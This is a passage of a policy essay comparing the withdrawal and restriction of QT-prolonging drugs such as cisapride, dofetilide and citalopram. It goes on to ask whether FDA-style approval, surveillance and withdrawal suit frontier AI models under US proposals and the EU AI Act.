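The early figures are probably too low. The 34 reports up to April 1996 in *Cisapride and fatal arrhythmia* (Wysowski and Bacsanyi, 1996) include only cases of torsades de pointes (TdP). Another 23 patients had a prolonged QT interval, which brings the total to 57 under the broader definition used for the final figure. Even from 57, the total grew sixfold in less than four years.

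A running total can only go up, so the warnings are better judged by how fast it rose. The count rose by about 13 a month in the year before the June 1998 warning, by about one a month over the next 16 months, and then by about 13 a month again until January 2000. The warning may have worked for a while, or the totals may have been counted in different ways. In its April 2000 letter to doctors, Janssen Pharmaceutica (2000) wrote that reports and risks "did not sufficiently decrease" despite its label changes and educational programmes.

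Of the 341 cases in *Postmarketing reports of QT prolongation and ventricular arrhythmia in association with cisapride* (Wysowski, Corken and colleagues, 2001), 117 were QT prolongation, 107 were TdP, and the rest were other arrhythmias, cardiac arrest or sudden death. Eighty patients (23%) died. A report alone doesn't prove that cisapride was responsible, but in some cases the problem went away when the patient stopped taking the drug and came back when they started again.

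Of the 341 patients, 126 (37%) were also taking a drug that inhibits CYP3A4. About 85% had a known risk factor, such as one of these drugs, heart disease or low potassium. Supporters of restriction can reasonably conclude that doctors could have prevented most of these cases by following the label. Supporters of withdrawal can reply that the label had warned of many of these risk factors for years, and that a study of prescribing after the 1998 label change found little improvement. The remaining 15%, about 51 people, had no known risk factor.

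By January 2000, the cisapride label required doctors to make many checks before prescribing the drug. CredibleMeds summarised the new instructions in *The Dangers of Cisapride Drug Interactions* (2000): every patient should have an ECG first, and nobody with a QTc above 450 ms should take the drug. Patients on diuretics also needed blood tests before treatment and at intervals during it. According to the FDA, the revised label ruled out cisapride for people with heart, kidney or lung disease, an eating disorder, dehydration or persistent vomiting, and for people taking certain drugs from nine groups, including antibiotics and antidepressants.

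The ban on prescribing cisapride to people with eating disorders would have covered a patient like Vanessa Young, a 15-year-old Canadian with bulimia. *Application of sex/gender-specific medicine in healthcare* reports that she died after taking the drug for stomach discomfort. The writer, a gastroenterologist who had often prescribed cisapride, recalls being shocked by the news of her death in 2000. Not every specialist who regularly used the drug knew how dangerous it could be.

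The pharmacologist Raymond Woosley said in *KO'ing QT Syndrome* (Drug Topics, 2001) that cisapride left the market "because the community couldn't use it as directed", not because it was especially dangerous when people did. The article also described a test of drug-interaction software in 516 US pharmacies. About 8% of the programs failed to correctly identify the dangerous combinations of cisapride with erythromycin and fluconazole. Those who favour withdrawal judge a drug by its risk as ordinary doctors prescribe it, pharmacists dispense it and patients take it, however safe it might be under ideal conditions.

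On 23 March 2000 the FDA announced that Janssen, after consulting the agency, would end general US sales of cisapride. The final label, which recommended an ECG, was only two months old. The FDA also cancelled a public meeting, due on 12 April, where its advisers were to discuss further ways to reduce the harm. The case against cisapride is weakest here, because the FDA and Janssen gave up on restriction before anyone could know whether its strictest form worked.

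But waiting would also have led to deaths. Public Citizen's *Letter Requesting Ban on Cisapride (Propulsid)* (2000) listed 23 more deaths that the FDA had learned of between 1 January and 28 March, bringing the total to 103. More than half of the 23 were under 60, and the youngest was a nine-month-old boy. Janssen planned to keep marketing the drug until 14 July and to let pharmacies sell their stocks until mid-August. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called this reckless and demanded that the FDA get the drug off the shelves within two weeks. If a drug is too dangerous for general use, it is hard to justify selling it for almost five more months, except to give doctors time to switch their patients safely.

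If the FDA had kept the drug but halved the maximum dose to match Europe's, the US rate of reported arrhythmias would probably still have been much higher than the European rate. The US rate was about ten times as high, but only 28.7% of the US reports of serious arrhythmia and sudden death involved more than the European maximum. Without those cases, it would still have been about seven times as high, so other differences must account for most of the gap.

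Cisapride didn't stay on the market in Britain either, despite the lower rate. According to GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, the UK suspended it from 28 July 2000, two weeks after US marketing ended, and the government's advisers on drug safety said that all treatment should stop. The UK regulator had allowed only half the American dose, but it reached much the same conclusion.

Reports of TdP to the FDA stopped rising around 2001, soon after cisapride left the market. One would expect this if the withdrawals worked, but new rules for testing drugs before approval came in over the same years, so the withdrawals may not be the only cause.

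### The patients who lost a working drug

Hundreds of thousands of Americans were taking cisapride, and the great majority never had a dangerous arrhythmia. Withdrawal protected a few patients, most of whom had risk factors that doctors could have found, but it also took the drug away from many people who were benefiting from it. How much those people lost depends on what they could take instead and how well it worked.

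Glessner and Heller, in *Changes in Related Drug Class Utilization After Market Withdrawal of Cisapride*, followed 2,644 users in a Pennsylvania programme that pays for older people's medicines. Their average age was 80. The table shows the share taking each type of drug before the programme restricted cisapride and after the drug left the market, for the 2,464 who stayed enrolled:

| Drug | Before | After |
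|---|---|---|
| Cisapride | 100% | 0.5% |
| Proton pump inhibitors, such as omeprazole | 53.9% | 53.4% |
| H2 blockers, such as famotidine | 16.5% | 14.4% |
| Metoclopramide | 7.6% | 16.4% |
| Any of these | 100% | 70.9% |

More than half of the patients were already taking a proton pump inhibitor, which strongly reduces stomach acid, and hardly any others started one. Doses didn't rise significantly either. About 29% ended up on none of these drugs. If most patients had badly needed cisapride, their doctors would probably have replaced it more often, so these figures suggest that many could manage without it. But the figures don't prove this, because Glessner and Heller had no information on symptoms. Some patients may have put up with their symptoms, bought remedies without a prescription, gone into hospital or died.

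The increase in metoclopramide use is more worrying. Metoclopramide also helps the stomach to empty, but it affects the brain. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *REMINDER —The Heartburn Drug Metoclopramide (REGLAN) Can Cause Drug-Induced Movement Disorders* (2005) reports that experts at the FDA and Duke University were concerned that wider use would cause more tardive dyskinesia, which involves jerky, involuntary movements and can be permanent. The FDA had received 87 reports of it between 1980 and June 2003, mostly in older women. On average, these patients had taken metoclopramide for about two years, although the recommended limit was 12 weeks. Doctors had therefore replaced one often-misused drug with another. The new danger was rarely fatal, but it means the withdrawal helped fewer people overall.

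Another possible replacement, domperidone, wasn't on sale in the United States. Richter, a gastroenterologist at the Cleveland Clinic, pointed out in 2000 that it works much like metoclopramide with fewer side effects, because it doesn't cross from the blood into the brain. But domperidone can also prolong the QT interval, so it wasn't an ideal replacement.

The objection is most serious for people with severe disorders of gut movement. Kidane, Manji and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Serotonergic Drugs in Canada for Gastrointestinal Motility Disorders*, studied 128 patients referred to a Canadian hospital for possible removal of part of the bowel. Ninety-seven had surgery. Afterwards, 31 needed intravenous fluids at home, and three of those died of complications from the line. Only a quarter of the 128 had ever tried a drug of cisapride's type, which the researchers attribute mainly to the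 withdrawal of cisapride and of tegaserod, a similar drug. They conclude that the drugs would probably have done such patients less harm than the operations.

The study can't show how many operations the drugs would have prevented. Among patients who had tried one, 72% had surgery, compared with 77% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also biased against the drugs, because anyone they had helped enough would never have come to the clinic. Some of the patients arrived while cisapride or tegaserod was still on sale, so their doctors could have prescribed one and didn't. Still, an argument about heartburn doesn't apply to patients facing bowel surgery, for whom a small risk of TdP might well be worth taking.

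Supporters of withdrawal can answer this with a limited-access programme like Janssen's, under which patients who had run out of other options could still get cisapride if a specialist was involved. Public Citizen pointed to phenformin, a diabetes drug that left the US market in 1978 after causing many deaths. Like cisapride, phenformin had hundreds of thousands of users, but only three or four thousand continued taking it under a similar programme, and their number soon dwindled. FDA officials expected about the same number of patients to qualify for cisapride.

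But these programmes are a burden. Janssen's was officially research, so each doctor had to get approval from an ethics board and the patient's written consent, file a form with the FDA, and repeat the ECG and blood tests at regular intervals. Some patients who would have qualified probably never got the drug, because their doctor didn't have the time or the nearest specialist was too far away. Better drugs eventually came along for some of them, but patients who lost cisapride in 2000 had to wait years. Tack, Camilleri and colleagues (2012), in *Systematic review*, found no reports of heart problems with newer drugs such as prucalopride, which act on the same target in the gut as cisapride but don't affect the hERG channel.

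## The case for keeping a dangerous drug under restrictions

Newer drugs eventually made it easier to do without terfenadine and cisapride. For some illnesses no such replacement exists, and a regulator that withdraws the best drug leaves patients with a worse one or none. Supporters of restriction argue that such a drug should stay on sale if most of its danger is limited to certain doses, patients or days of treatment, because doctors can then avoid much of the harm and keep the benefit. The argument depends on how serious the disease is and how much of the risk the controls remove.

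### Dofetilide: three days in hospital

Dofetilide treats atrial fibrillation, in which the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of beating. It blocks the hERG channel, so heart tissue recovers more slowly and is less able to sustain the abnormal rhythm. The same block causes TdP, so the maker can't remove the danger without losing the benefit.

Dofetilide makes patients much more likely to keep a normal heart rhythm. The US label, FDA's *TIKOSYN (dofetilide) Capsules*, describes two trials in which patients took the drug or a placebo after doctors had restored their normal rhythm. On the top dose of 500 micrograms twice a day, an estimated 58% and 66% of patients still had a normal rhythm after a year, compared with 25% and 21% on placebo. The label reserves the drug for people with severe symptoms. Many of them have few good alternatives, because some other rhythm drugs increased deaths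 among heart attack survivors, and amiodarone can damage the lungs and liver.

The first control is the dose. About 80% of each dose leaves the body in the urine, mostly unchanged, so the drug builds up in people with weak kidneys. Before treatment, doctors estimate creatinine clearance, a measure of how fast the kidneys clean the blood. *Risk Factors Associated with Unsuccessful Dofetilide Initiation* (2025) sets out the usual starting doses:

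- Above 60 ml a minute: 500 micrograms every 12 hours
- 40 to 60 ml a minute: 250 micrograms every 12 hours
- 20 to 39 ml a minute: 125 micrograms every 12 hours

Patients whose creatinine clearance is below 20 ml a minute should not take the drug, and neither should most people whose QTc is above 440 ms.

The second control is monitoring. Patients spend at least the first three days in a hospital or similar facility, under continuous ECG recording and near staff who can restart a heart. Doctors measure the QTc again two to three hours after the first dose. If the QTc has risen by more than 15%, they reduce the dose, and if it later passes 500 ms, they normally stop the drug.

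Three days is a sensible minimum because dofetilide takes two to three days to reach a steady level in the blood. In the main trials, 33 of the 43 cases of TdP (77%) occurred within the first three days. The risk also rose steeply with the dose. Among patients with atrial fibrillation and similar disorders, TdP affected 1 of 388 taking 250 micrograms twice a day, 6 of 703 taking more than 250 and up to 500, and 4 of 38 taking more than 500.

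The researchers introduced dosing by kidney function partway through the trials, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison:

| Patients | TdP before kidney-based dosing | TdP afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation and similar disorders | 6 of 193 (3.1%) | 5 of 1,153 (0.4%) |
| Severe heart failure | 7 of 148 (4.7%) | 18 of 614 (2.9%) |
| Recent heart attack | 3 of 101 (3.0%) | 4 of 648 (0.6%) |

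The rate fell by 86% in the first group but by only 38% in patients with severe heart failure. The numbers are small, and the comparison between the two periods was not randomized, so other changes may have contributed. Still, one would expect a fall with a drug whose danger depends so heavily on its concentration.

Two Danish trials, together called DIAMOND, tested whether patients with badly weakened hearts could take dofetilide without dying sooner. All the patients started treatment in hospital. Of 1,511 patients on dofetilide, 541 died (36%), compared with 560 of 1,517 on placebo (37%), even though 32 patients on dofetilide developed TdP. In the heart failure trial, dofetilide also reduced the share of patients who went back into hospital with worsening heart failure, from 38% on placebo to 30%.

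The evidence is less reassuring for patients with healthier hearts. In the trials of atrial fibrillation and similar disorders, 12 of 1,346 patients on dofetilide died, compared with 3 of 677 on placebo. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the estimated risk of death on dofetilide was 1.1 times that on placebo, but the plausible range was 0.3 to 4.3 times.

Rates of TdP have been similar in ordinary practice. *Safety of Oral Dofetilide for Rhythm Control of Atrial Fibrillation* (Abraham, Saliba and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 1,404 patients who started the drug at the Cleveland Clinic between 2008 and 2012. Seventeen (1.2%) developed TdP in hospital, and ten of these had a cardiac arrest. Staff resuscitated nine of the ten. Most of them would probably have died if they had taken their first doses at home, which is a strong argument for the hospital stay.

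But hospital monitoring can't cover the months that follow. A patient's kidneys can weaken after discharge, or another doctor may prescribe trimethoprim, which roughly doubles the body's exposure to dofetilide, for a bladder infection. *Drug-induced QT interval prolongation in patients with heart failure* (2024) cites a study of patients with thickened heart muscle, in which 10% of those taking dofetilide developed QT prolongation between 1 and 17 months after starting it in hospital. Abraham and colleagues also found that patients who stayed on dofetilide were about two and a half times as likely to die within a year as those who stopped. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove the drug was responsible.

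For years the United States had a third control. Only doctors enrolled in a special programme could prescribe dofetilide, and only enrolled pharmacies and hospitals could dispense it. Researchers at Duke University compared 47 patients on dofetilide with 117 on sotalol, a similar drug without such a programme. Doctors gave the recommended starting dose to 79% of the dofetilide patients but only 35% of the sotalol patients. They did an ECG after the first dose for 94% of the dofetilide patients and 43% of the sotalol patients. The programme seems to have improved care for patients who got dofetilide. It probably also led many doctors to choose sotalol, which they monitored less carefully although it can cause TdP too.

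The FDA ended the programme in March 2016. Its *Information for Tikosyn (dofetilide)* gives three reasons: prescribers had consistently shown that they understood the risks, treatment guidelines now included the instructions for starting the drug, and similar drugs were available without a programme. The last reason is the weakest, since it could equally have justified starting a programme for sotalol. The hospital stay remains on the label, and Pfizer's *Dosage and Administration* still tells doctors to monitor patients for at least three days.

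### Citalopram: a lower maximum dose

A dose limit is a much lighter restriction than a hospital stay. The label for citalopram, a common antidepressant, used to say that certain patients might need 60 mg a day. In August 2011 the FDA told doctors not to go above 40 mg. The agency had examined a trial in 119 adults, in which the drug lengthened the QTc by an average of 8.5 ms at 20 mg a day and 18.5 ms at 60 mg, and it estimated the effect of 40 mg at 12.6 ms. Trials had found that doses above 40 mg worked no better against depression, so on this evidence the limit would reduce the risk without making treatment less effective.

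The FDA also set a maximum of 20 mg for people over 60 and others whose bodies clear the drug slowly. It first ruled out citalopram for people born with long QT syndrome, an inherited tendency to TdP. In March 2012 the FDA softened this to "not recommended", because some of these patients might benefit from a low dose and have no good alternative. About 7.2 million Americans filled a prescription for citalopram in 2011, and roughly 6% of its use was at doses above 40 mg. If that share also applies to patients, the 40 mg limit affected more than 400,000 people.

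*Evaluation of the FDA warning against prescribing citalopram* (Zivin, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2013) questioned the 40 mg limit. It found no higher risk of death or dangerous arrhythmia above that dose, and patients on higher doses did better. FDA scientists replied that doctors tend to give lower doses to older and sicker patients, which makes low doses look dangerous. The study supports this explanation, because patients on high doses of sertraline, an antidepressant the warning didn't cover, also did better.

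The FDA scientists also pointed out that TdP is too rare for such a study to detect. If high doses of citalopram killed one extra patient in 12,000, they would have caused only about ten of the 2,519 deaths in the high-dose group. None of eight similar studies had found a higher risk with cisapride or terfenadine, although both drugs clearly cause TdP. Finding no extra deaths is therefore weak evidence that 60 mg is safe.

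A later study raised the more serious objection that the limit itself had harmed patients. Researchers followed 35,848 US veterans who were taking more than 40 mg a day when the warning came out. Rosenheck (2016) notes in the editorial *Risk Management and Unintended Consequences* that doctors had reduced the dose for 60% of them within six months. After a reduction, the risk of hospitalization or death was more than four times as high. The narrower risk of hospitalization for depression or death from any cause roughly doubled. Neither deaths nor hospitalizations for arrhythmia fell.

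A lower dose alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold increase. The rate of hospital stays or deaths was 27.3 per 100 patient-years after a reduction and 10.6 without one, but mental illness was the main diagnosis in only about a fifth of the events after a reduction. Without those events, the rate was still more than twice as high after a reduction, at about 22 per 100 patient-years compared with about 9. A smaller dose of an antidepressant could hardly have caused so many extra admissions for unrelated conditions, so the two groups probably differed in some way that the researchers couldn't adjust for.

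The study was also poorly suited to finding a benefit for the heart. A letter in response, *Citalopram discontinuation more harmful than gradual dosage reduction*, questioned whether the study had enough patients to detect a difference in something as rare as TdP. It also suggested that some people who couldn't tolerate high doses might have died before the study began, which would make high doses look safer among the survivors.

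Even so, the mental health admissions are worrying. They were more than three times as frequent after a dose reduction, and many of these patients had been taking over 60 mg for some time. The FDA has not changed its position. According to Psychiatric News, it declined to comment on the veterans' study specifically, but it had stood by the 40 mg limit after the earlier study. The limit makes sense for new patients, who lose nothing if 60 mg works no better than 40. For a patient who was already stable on 60 mg, a slow reduction, or an exception with regular ECGs, might have been safer than a quick cut.

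### Ondansetron: one dose removed

Regulators can also remove one dangerous dose of a drug and leave the other doses on sale. Hospitals used to give some chemotherapy patients 32 mg of ondansetron in one intravenous dose to prevent vomiting. In 2012 the FDA reported that this dose lengthened the QTc by an average of 20 ms at its peak, compared with 6 ms for an 8 mg dose, and companies stopped selling the 32 mg product. Doctors could still give smaller intravenous doses or tablets.

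Britain's NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service gives similar advice. It associates intravenous doses above the usual 16 mg limit with an increase of more than 10 ms and a higher risk of TdP. It sees no need for ECG monitoring in patients without risk factors. For those with risk factors that doctors can't correct, it recommends an ECG and blood tests before and during intravenous or prolonged treatment.

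This restriction was easier to apply than the limit on citalopram. Most people take ondansetron for a short time, so the restriction disrupted few long-established treatments. Removing the product also made safety depend less on doctors remembering a warning. A hospital could still make up a 32 mg dose from smaller vials, but someone would have to do it deliberately.

### Cancer drugs with boxed warnings

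Vandetanib treats medullary thyroid cancer that has spread or that surgeons can't remove. The FDA approved it in 2011 with a boxed warning about QT prolongation, TdP and sudden death. Doctors had to complete training before they could prescribe it, and a safety programme was meant to make sure they monitored patients' hearts.

The ASCO Post's *FDA Removes Vandetanib REMS Program* reports that the FDA ended that programme on 25 September 2025. Over more than a decade, the programme's assessments had found no cases of TdP or unexplained sudden death among US patients taking the drug. The FDA concluded that cancer specialists now knew how to manage the risk and routinely checked patients' hearts. In January 2026, the FDA's letter *Supplement Approval* approved removing all text about the programme from the label, but the boxed warning about the heart remained.

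This result is encouraging, but medullary thyroid cancer is rare and few people take the drug. If 1,000 patients had taken it without any cases of TdP, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. That risk would be far too high for a hay fever tablet, but it could be well worth accepting for someone with advanced cancer, particularly if doctors watch for the warning signs. Patients now have newer treatments, such as selpercatinib for tumours with a particular genetic change, but selpercatinib can also lengthen the QT interval.

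The argument is even stronger for arsenic trioxide, a treatment for acute promyelocytic leukaemia. This cancer can kill within days or weeks, and arsenic trioxide combined with a form of vitamin A now cures most patients. The drug's US label has a boxed warning about its effects on the heart, and doctors do an ECG and correct low potassium and magnesium before the first dose. With these precautions, patients would lose far more from the drug's withdrawal than they risk from TdP.

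### Sertindole: back on sale after a suspension

Sertindole shows that a regulator can reverse its decision. The maker, Lundbeck, suspended sales of this antipsychotic in 1998 after reports of arrhythmias and sudden deaths. European regulators later allowed it back for people with schizophrenia who couldn't tolerate at least one other antipsychotic, and required ECGs before and during treatment.

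As part of sertindole's return to the market, Lundbeck funded the Sertindole Cohort Prospective study (SCoP). The trial randomly assigned 9,858 people with schizophrenia to sertindole or risperidone, a common antipsychotic with a smaller effect on the QT interval. Patients and doctors knew which drug each patient was taking, but the experts who classified the deaths did not.

Sixty-four patients died on sertindole and 61 on risperidone. After adjusting for length of treatment, the risk of death was an estimated 1.12 times as high on sertindole, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.50. The trial found no clear difference in overall deaths, but it couldn't rule out an increase of up to 50%.

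The causes of death were more troubling. The trial's independent safety committee attributed 31 deaths on sertindole to the heart, compared with 12 on risperidone. The risk of cardiac death was almost three times as high on sertindole, with about one extra cardiac death for every 260 people assigned to it. Total deaths were close because fewer people on sertindole died of other causes, 33 against 49. The overall balance may be acceptable if sertindole prevents some of those other deaths, for example by reducing suicide, but if that difference was due to chance, the drug increases deaths overall.

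Supporters of restriction can use the trial to argue for keeping sertindole as a second or third choice. Schizophrenia is a serious illness, and many patients stop taking antipsychotics because of side effects, so another option can be valuable. But someone who does well on risperidone has little reason to take a drug with a higher risk of cardiac death, even with regular ECGs. The requirement to try another drug first is therefore at least as important as the monitoring.

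### Older drugs with safer alternatives

Regulators have also kept some drugs that seem to have safer alternatives. For this reason, Rashmi Shah and colleagues consider the response to QT prolongation only a partial success. Their examples include haloperidol, which doctors could replace with other antipsychotics, and domperidone, which they could replace with other drugs that help the stomach empty. They also list ondansetron, which could be replaced with granisetron or palonosetron, and citalopram, which could be replaced with escitalopram.

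A dangerous drug may be worth keeping because an alternative that is safer for the heart may be worse in other ways. Haloperidol lengthens the QTc by an average of 10 to 20 ms at standard doses, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service, while olanzapine and aripiprazole usually add less than 10 ms. But olanzapine often causes weight gain and diabetes. Haloperidol is also cheap, and doctors can inject it when a patient is dangerously agitated. These advantages are a reason to keep it available, though not to prescribe it routinely to someone with heart disease.

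The case for keeping domperidone is similar. Its main competitor, metoclopramide, can cause lasting movement disorders, a risk many American patients faced after cisapride left the market. The danger from domperidone is greatest in people over 60, at doses above 30 mg a day, and in combination with certain other drugs. In 2014 European regulators limited it to nausea and vomiting, normally for no more than a week and at no more than 30 mg a day for adults. These limits avoid much of the danger for people with a brief stomach illness, but they don't help those with chronic stomach disorders, who may need the drug for months and have the fewest alternatives.

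The case for keeping ondansetron is that the restrictions leave little risk to remove. For patients without risk factors, the NHS service puts it in the same low-risk group as palonosetron. Palonosetron has better evidence behind it. A dedicated study found no significant effect on the QT interval, and regulators then removed its warnings. It is a sensible choice for a patient with a weak heart or low potassium, but withdrawing ondansetron from everyone else would prevent very few cases of TdP.

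Citalopram is the hardest of the four to defend, because escitalopram can replace it much as fexofenadine replaced terfenadine. Citalopram is a mixture of two mirror-image molecules, only one of which treats depression. Escitalopram contains only that one. A 10 mg dose of escitalopram works as well as 20 mg of citalopram, but in the FDA's figures it lengthens the QTc by 4.5 ms instead of 8.5 ms.

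Replacing citalopram with escitalopram would improve safety less than replacing terfenadine with fexofenadine did. Fexofenadine didn't lengthen the QT interval, whereas escitalopram still does, and the NHS service advises against both antidepressants for people who already have a prolonged QT interval. If each additional 10 ms raises the risk of TdP by 5 to 7%, the 4 ms difference between the two raises it by only about 2 to 3%. For that small gain, a withdrawal would have forced millions of people to change a treatment that was working, with some risk of a relapse. New patients have no such reason to prefer citalopram, so doctors could start them on escitalopram or sertraline and let the use of citalopram decline without a ban.

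## Whether drug regulation is a sound model for AI

Drug regulators can refuse to approve a drug, control its label, collect reports of harm and end its sale. No authority in the United States or the European Union has all of these powers over the general-purpose AI models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some researchers and officials think an authority should have them. Their critics think AI models differ too much from drugs for the same system to work.

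### The case for an "FDA for AI"

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommended an FDA-like regime for AI at a congressional hearing, as Carpenter and Ezell recount in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). That December, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) applied lessons from the FDA to foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products. By May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, wanted future models to go through a process and be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

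Much of the argument is about who has to prove what. Under the FDA's system, the manufacturer has to prove that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. Without an approval system, authorities usually investigate after something has gone wrong. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute objects that this leaves the hardest work to people with few resources, that victims often need public attention to get redress, and that penalties may come long after the harm.

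The AI Now Institute also criticises AI policy for concentrating on risk and paying too little attention to whether systems work. The FDA considers both when it regulates drugs. An agency that looked only at risk would have had no new reason to act against terfenadine when fexofenadine became available.

Carpenter and Ezell explain that when a product needs approval, the regulator requires tests whose results determine whether the company may go on to the next stage or sell the product. The regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the company does, so the company runs more tests than it would have chosen to. The company also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, since drug companies earn most from their newest products and need approval for each one. This may partly explain why Hoechst and Janssen withdrew terfenadine and cisapride without waiting for a final order.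 An AI company that needs no approval for its next model has less to lose by refusing to withdraw a current one.

Few advocates of drug-style approval for AI expect it to work immediately. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for seriously considering approval for frontier AI, the most capable models, but it gives governments seven recommendations to pursue first. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Just Security, 2026) proposes a narrower start, with hacking. Whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw is a fairly objective question, so a government could set a threshold and require a review of any model that exceeds it. Experts disagree much more about how to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

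### The case against

Some critics object to government vetting of any kind. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, expects it to do little for security and to significantly harm innovation and competition. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, predicts that the industry would gain too much influence over the agency, or that officials would use the agency to punish companies they dislike. Such punishment is a greater worry for AI than for most products, because models produce speech. But these are mainly objections to government approval itself, and Londoño considers the FDA's process deeply flawed too. Someone who thinks the FDA does more good than harm needs a separate reason to reject the same approach for AI.

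The usual objection to regulating AI like drugs is that an AI model is very different from a drug. A drug has a known formula, an approved use and a recommended dose, whereas a model has no fixed use or dose and its developer keeps updating it. Some people try to make models do harm, and there is no agreed trial of their benefits. The Just Security article concedes that a model's behaviour also depends on any further training and on the other software that users connect it to.

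Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that help make drug approval work. The last column of this table is a rough judgement of how well frontier AI meets each one, based partly on their analysis and partly on more recent events.

| Condition | In drug regulation | In frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | A registered molecule | Poor: versions change, and other companies build models into their own products |
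| Identifiable companies | High costs and patents make developers easy to find | Good for the largest developers, poor for people who adapt open weights |
| Tests that measure the risk | Known harms, such as liver damage, and established statistics | Fairly good for hacking, poor for many other dangers |
| Regulators can see that testing takes place | Companies register a drug before they study it in people | Partial: developers do much of the testing themselves |
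| Regulators can see development and sale | Insurers and licensed providers make secret sales difficult | Good for public services, poor for models that a company uses only internally |
| An industry that makes oversight manageable | A limited number of companies, with doctors to help enforce the rules | Few leading developers, but no equivalent of a prescriber |

Drugs don't always meet these conditions either. Carpenter and Ezell describe trials in which harms are likely to be common enough for ordinary statistics, but TdP is often much rarer. If a drug causes TdP in 1 of every 10,000 users, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of finding no cases. The FDA approved both terfenadine and cisapride before doctors discovered the danger. Most of the protection against this type of harm came from reporting, label changes and withdrawal. An AI regulator could therefore copy these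 useful parts of the drug system even if approval proved unworkable.

### Which parts of the drug system each difference affects

The lack of a fixed use is mainly a problem for approval. A drug company tests a drug for the use it proposes, but nobody can test a general-purpose model for every task it might perform. The AI Now Institute concludes that the FDA's approach works best for finished applications, which a company can test for a stated purpose. The FDA already regulates some of these, and *Certified Safe* notes that the agency had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. For the underlying models, AI Now suggests that financial regulation may be a better guide, because it deals with risks that spread through a system.

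Withdrawal depends less on a product having a fixed use. The FDA had to deal with the harm from cisapride whatever doctors had prescribed it for, and a regulator doesn't need a complete list of a model's uses to decide that one failure is too dangerous. It does need to consider what people would lose, because withdrawing a general-purpose model ends its harmless uses too. Blocking the dangerous use will often be better, and lawmakers can target a use directly, as the EU did when it banned "nudification" apps.

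The lack of a dose for AI systems affects only one type of restriction. A lower dose makes dofetilide safer, and a cap on the number of requests can similarly limit harms that depend on volume, such as mass fraud. But a cap does little if a single answer is enough to cause the harm.

Updates affect both approval and surveillance, because both rely on evidence about a stable product. The FDA's reports on cisapride built up over several years, and all concerned the same molecule. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and reports about the old version may not apply to the new one. Approval would also go out of date unless the developer had to submit important changes for review. The EU's AI Act could help identify such changes. For high-risk AI systems, it defines a "substantial modification" as an unplanned change that affects compliance with the rules or alters the system's intended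 purpose.

A developer may be able to repair a faulty model with an update, whereas Pfizer can't remove dofetilide's effect on the hERG channel without losing the drug's benefit. But a developer can retire one version and release another with the same fault. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that a provider can simply report that it has shut down one model and is using a different one. An order to withdraw a model should therefore also require the company to test any replacement for the same failure.

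Deliberate misuse mostly weakens restrictions. Patients may ignore a label, but they rarely look for ways to give themselves TdP. Some AI users look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and share the ones that work. Tests before release will underestimate this danger unless the testers try to jailbreak the model too. Drug regulation has dealt with a milder version of this problem. Clinic staff often watch patients swallow their methadone, partly to stop them from selling it. If people can easily defeat an AI model's restrictions, the case for withdrawing it is stronger, but if its weights are open, the people most determined to misuse it will keep their copies.

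AI models have no agreed trial of benefit, and for withdrawal this is their most important difference from drugs. European medicines law requires authorities to act when the balance of benefit and risk is unfavourable, which they can't judge without knowing the benefit. A trial could measure how much time a model saves programmers or how many errors it helps doctors avoid, but there is no accepted way to add up such results across thousands of uses. A regulator could more easily compare two models on the same tasks. This is also closer to what the FDA did with terfenadine. It didn't have to put a value on hay fever relief because fexofenadine provided the same relief.

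Carpenter and Ezell also raise the problem of what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where people can't assign probabilities to the possible harms and may not even be able to list them. This is a serious problem for approval, which requires a company to show that its model is safe in general. The problem is smaller once a dangerous failure mode is known, because the regulator then knows what to look for, even if it can't yet estimate how often the failure will occur.

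### What EU law allows

The EU has adopted something like the later stages of drug regulation, but not approval before release. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha calls the AI Act "product safety legislation at heart", but companies don't need the European Commission's approval to release a general-purpose model. The Commission can act against the model afterwards.

The European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the Act distinguishes withdrawal from recall. Withdrawal means preventing an AI system in the supply chain from "being made available on the market". Recall also affects customers who already have the system, and means returning it to the provider "or taking out of service or disabling the use" of it. By these definitions, ending the sale of cisapride was a withdrawal, and collecting tablets from patients' homes would have been a recall. The two differ little for a model that runs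 on the developer's servers, because switching off the service does both. If the model's weights are open, the developer can stop offering the download but can't disable the copies that people already have.

Both definitions cover AI systems, but the Commission's power is over general-purpose models, which are components of those systems. Article 3 doesn't define withdrawal or recall for models, so there may be disputes about what a company has to do, for instance when customers have built the model into their own products.

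The power itself is in the European Commission's text of *Article 93*. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to:

- comply with its general duties under the Act
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk (one with large effects on the EU's market or on public health, safety or rights)
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

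Article 93 sets no separate test for withdrawing a model, although it sets one for the milder step listed before it. It also doesn't mention benefit. A company with a dangerous but very useful model would have to argue that withdrawal is not "necessary and appropriate", whereas a drug maker can rely on an explicit balance of benefit and risk.

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" these measures, and *Article 101* lets it fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

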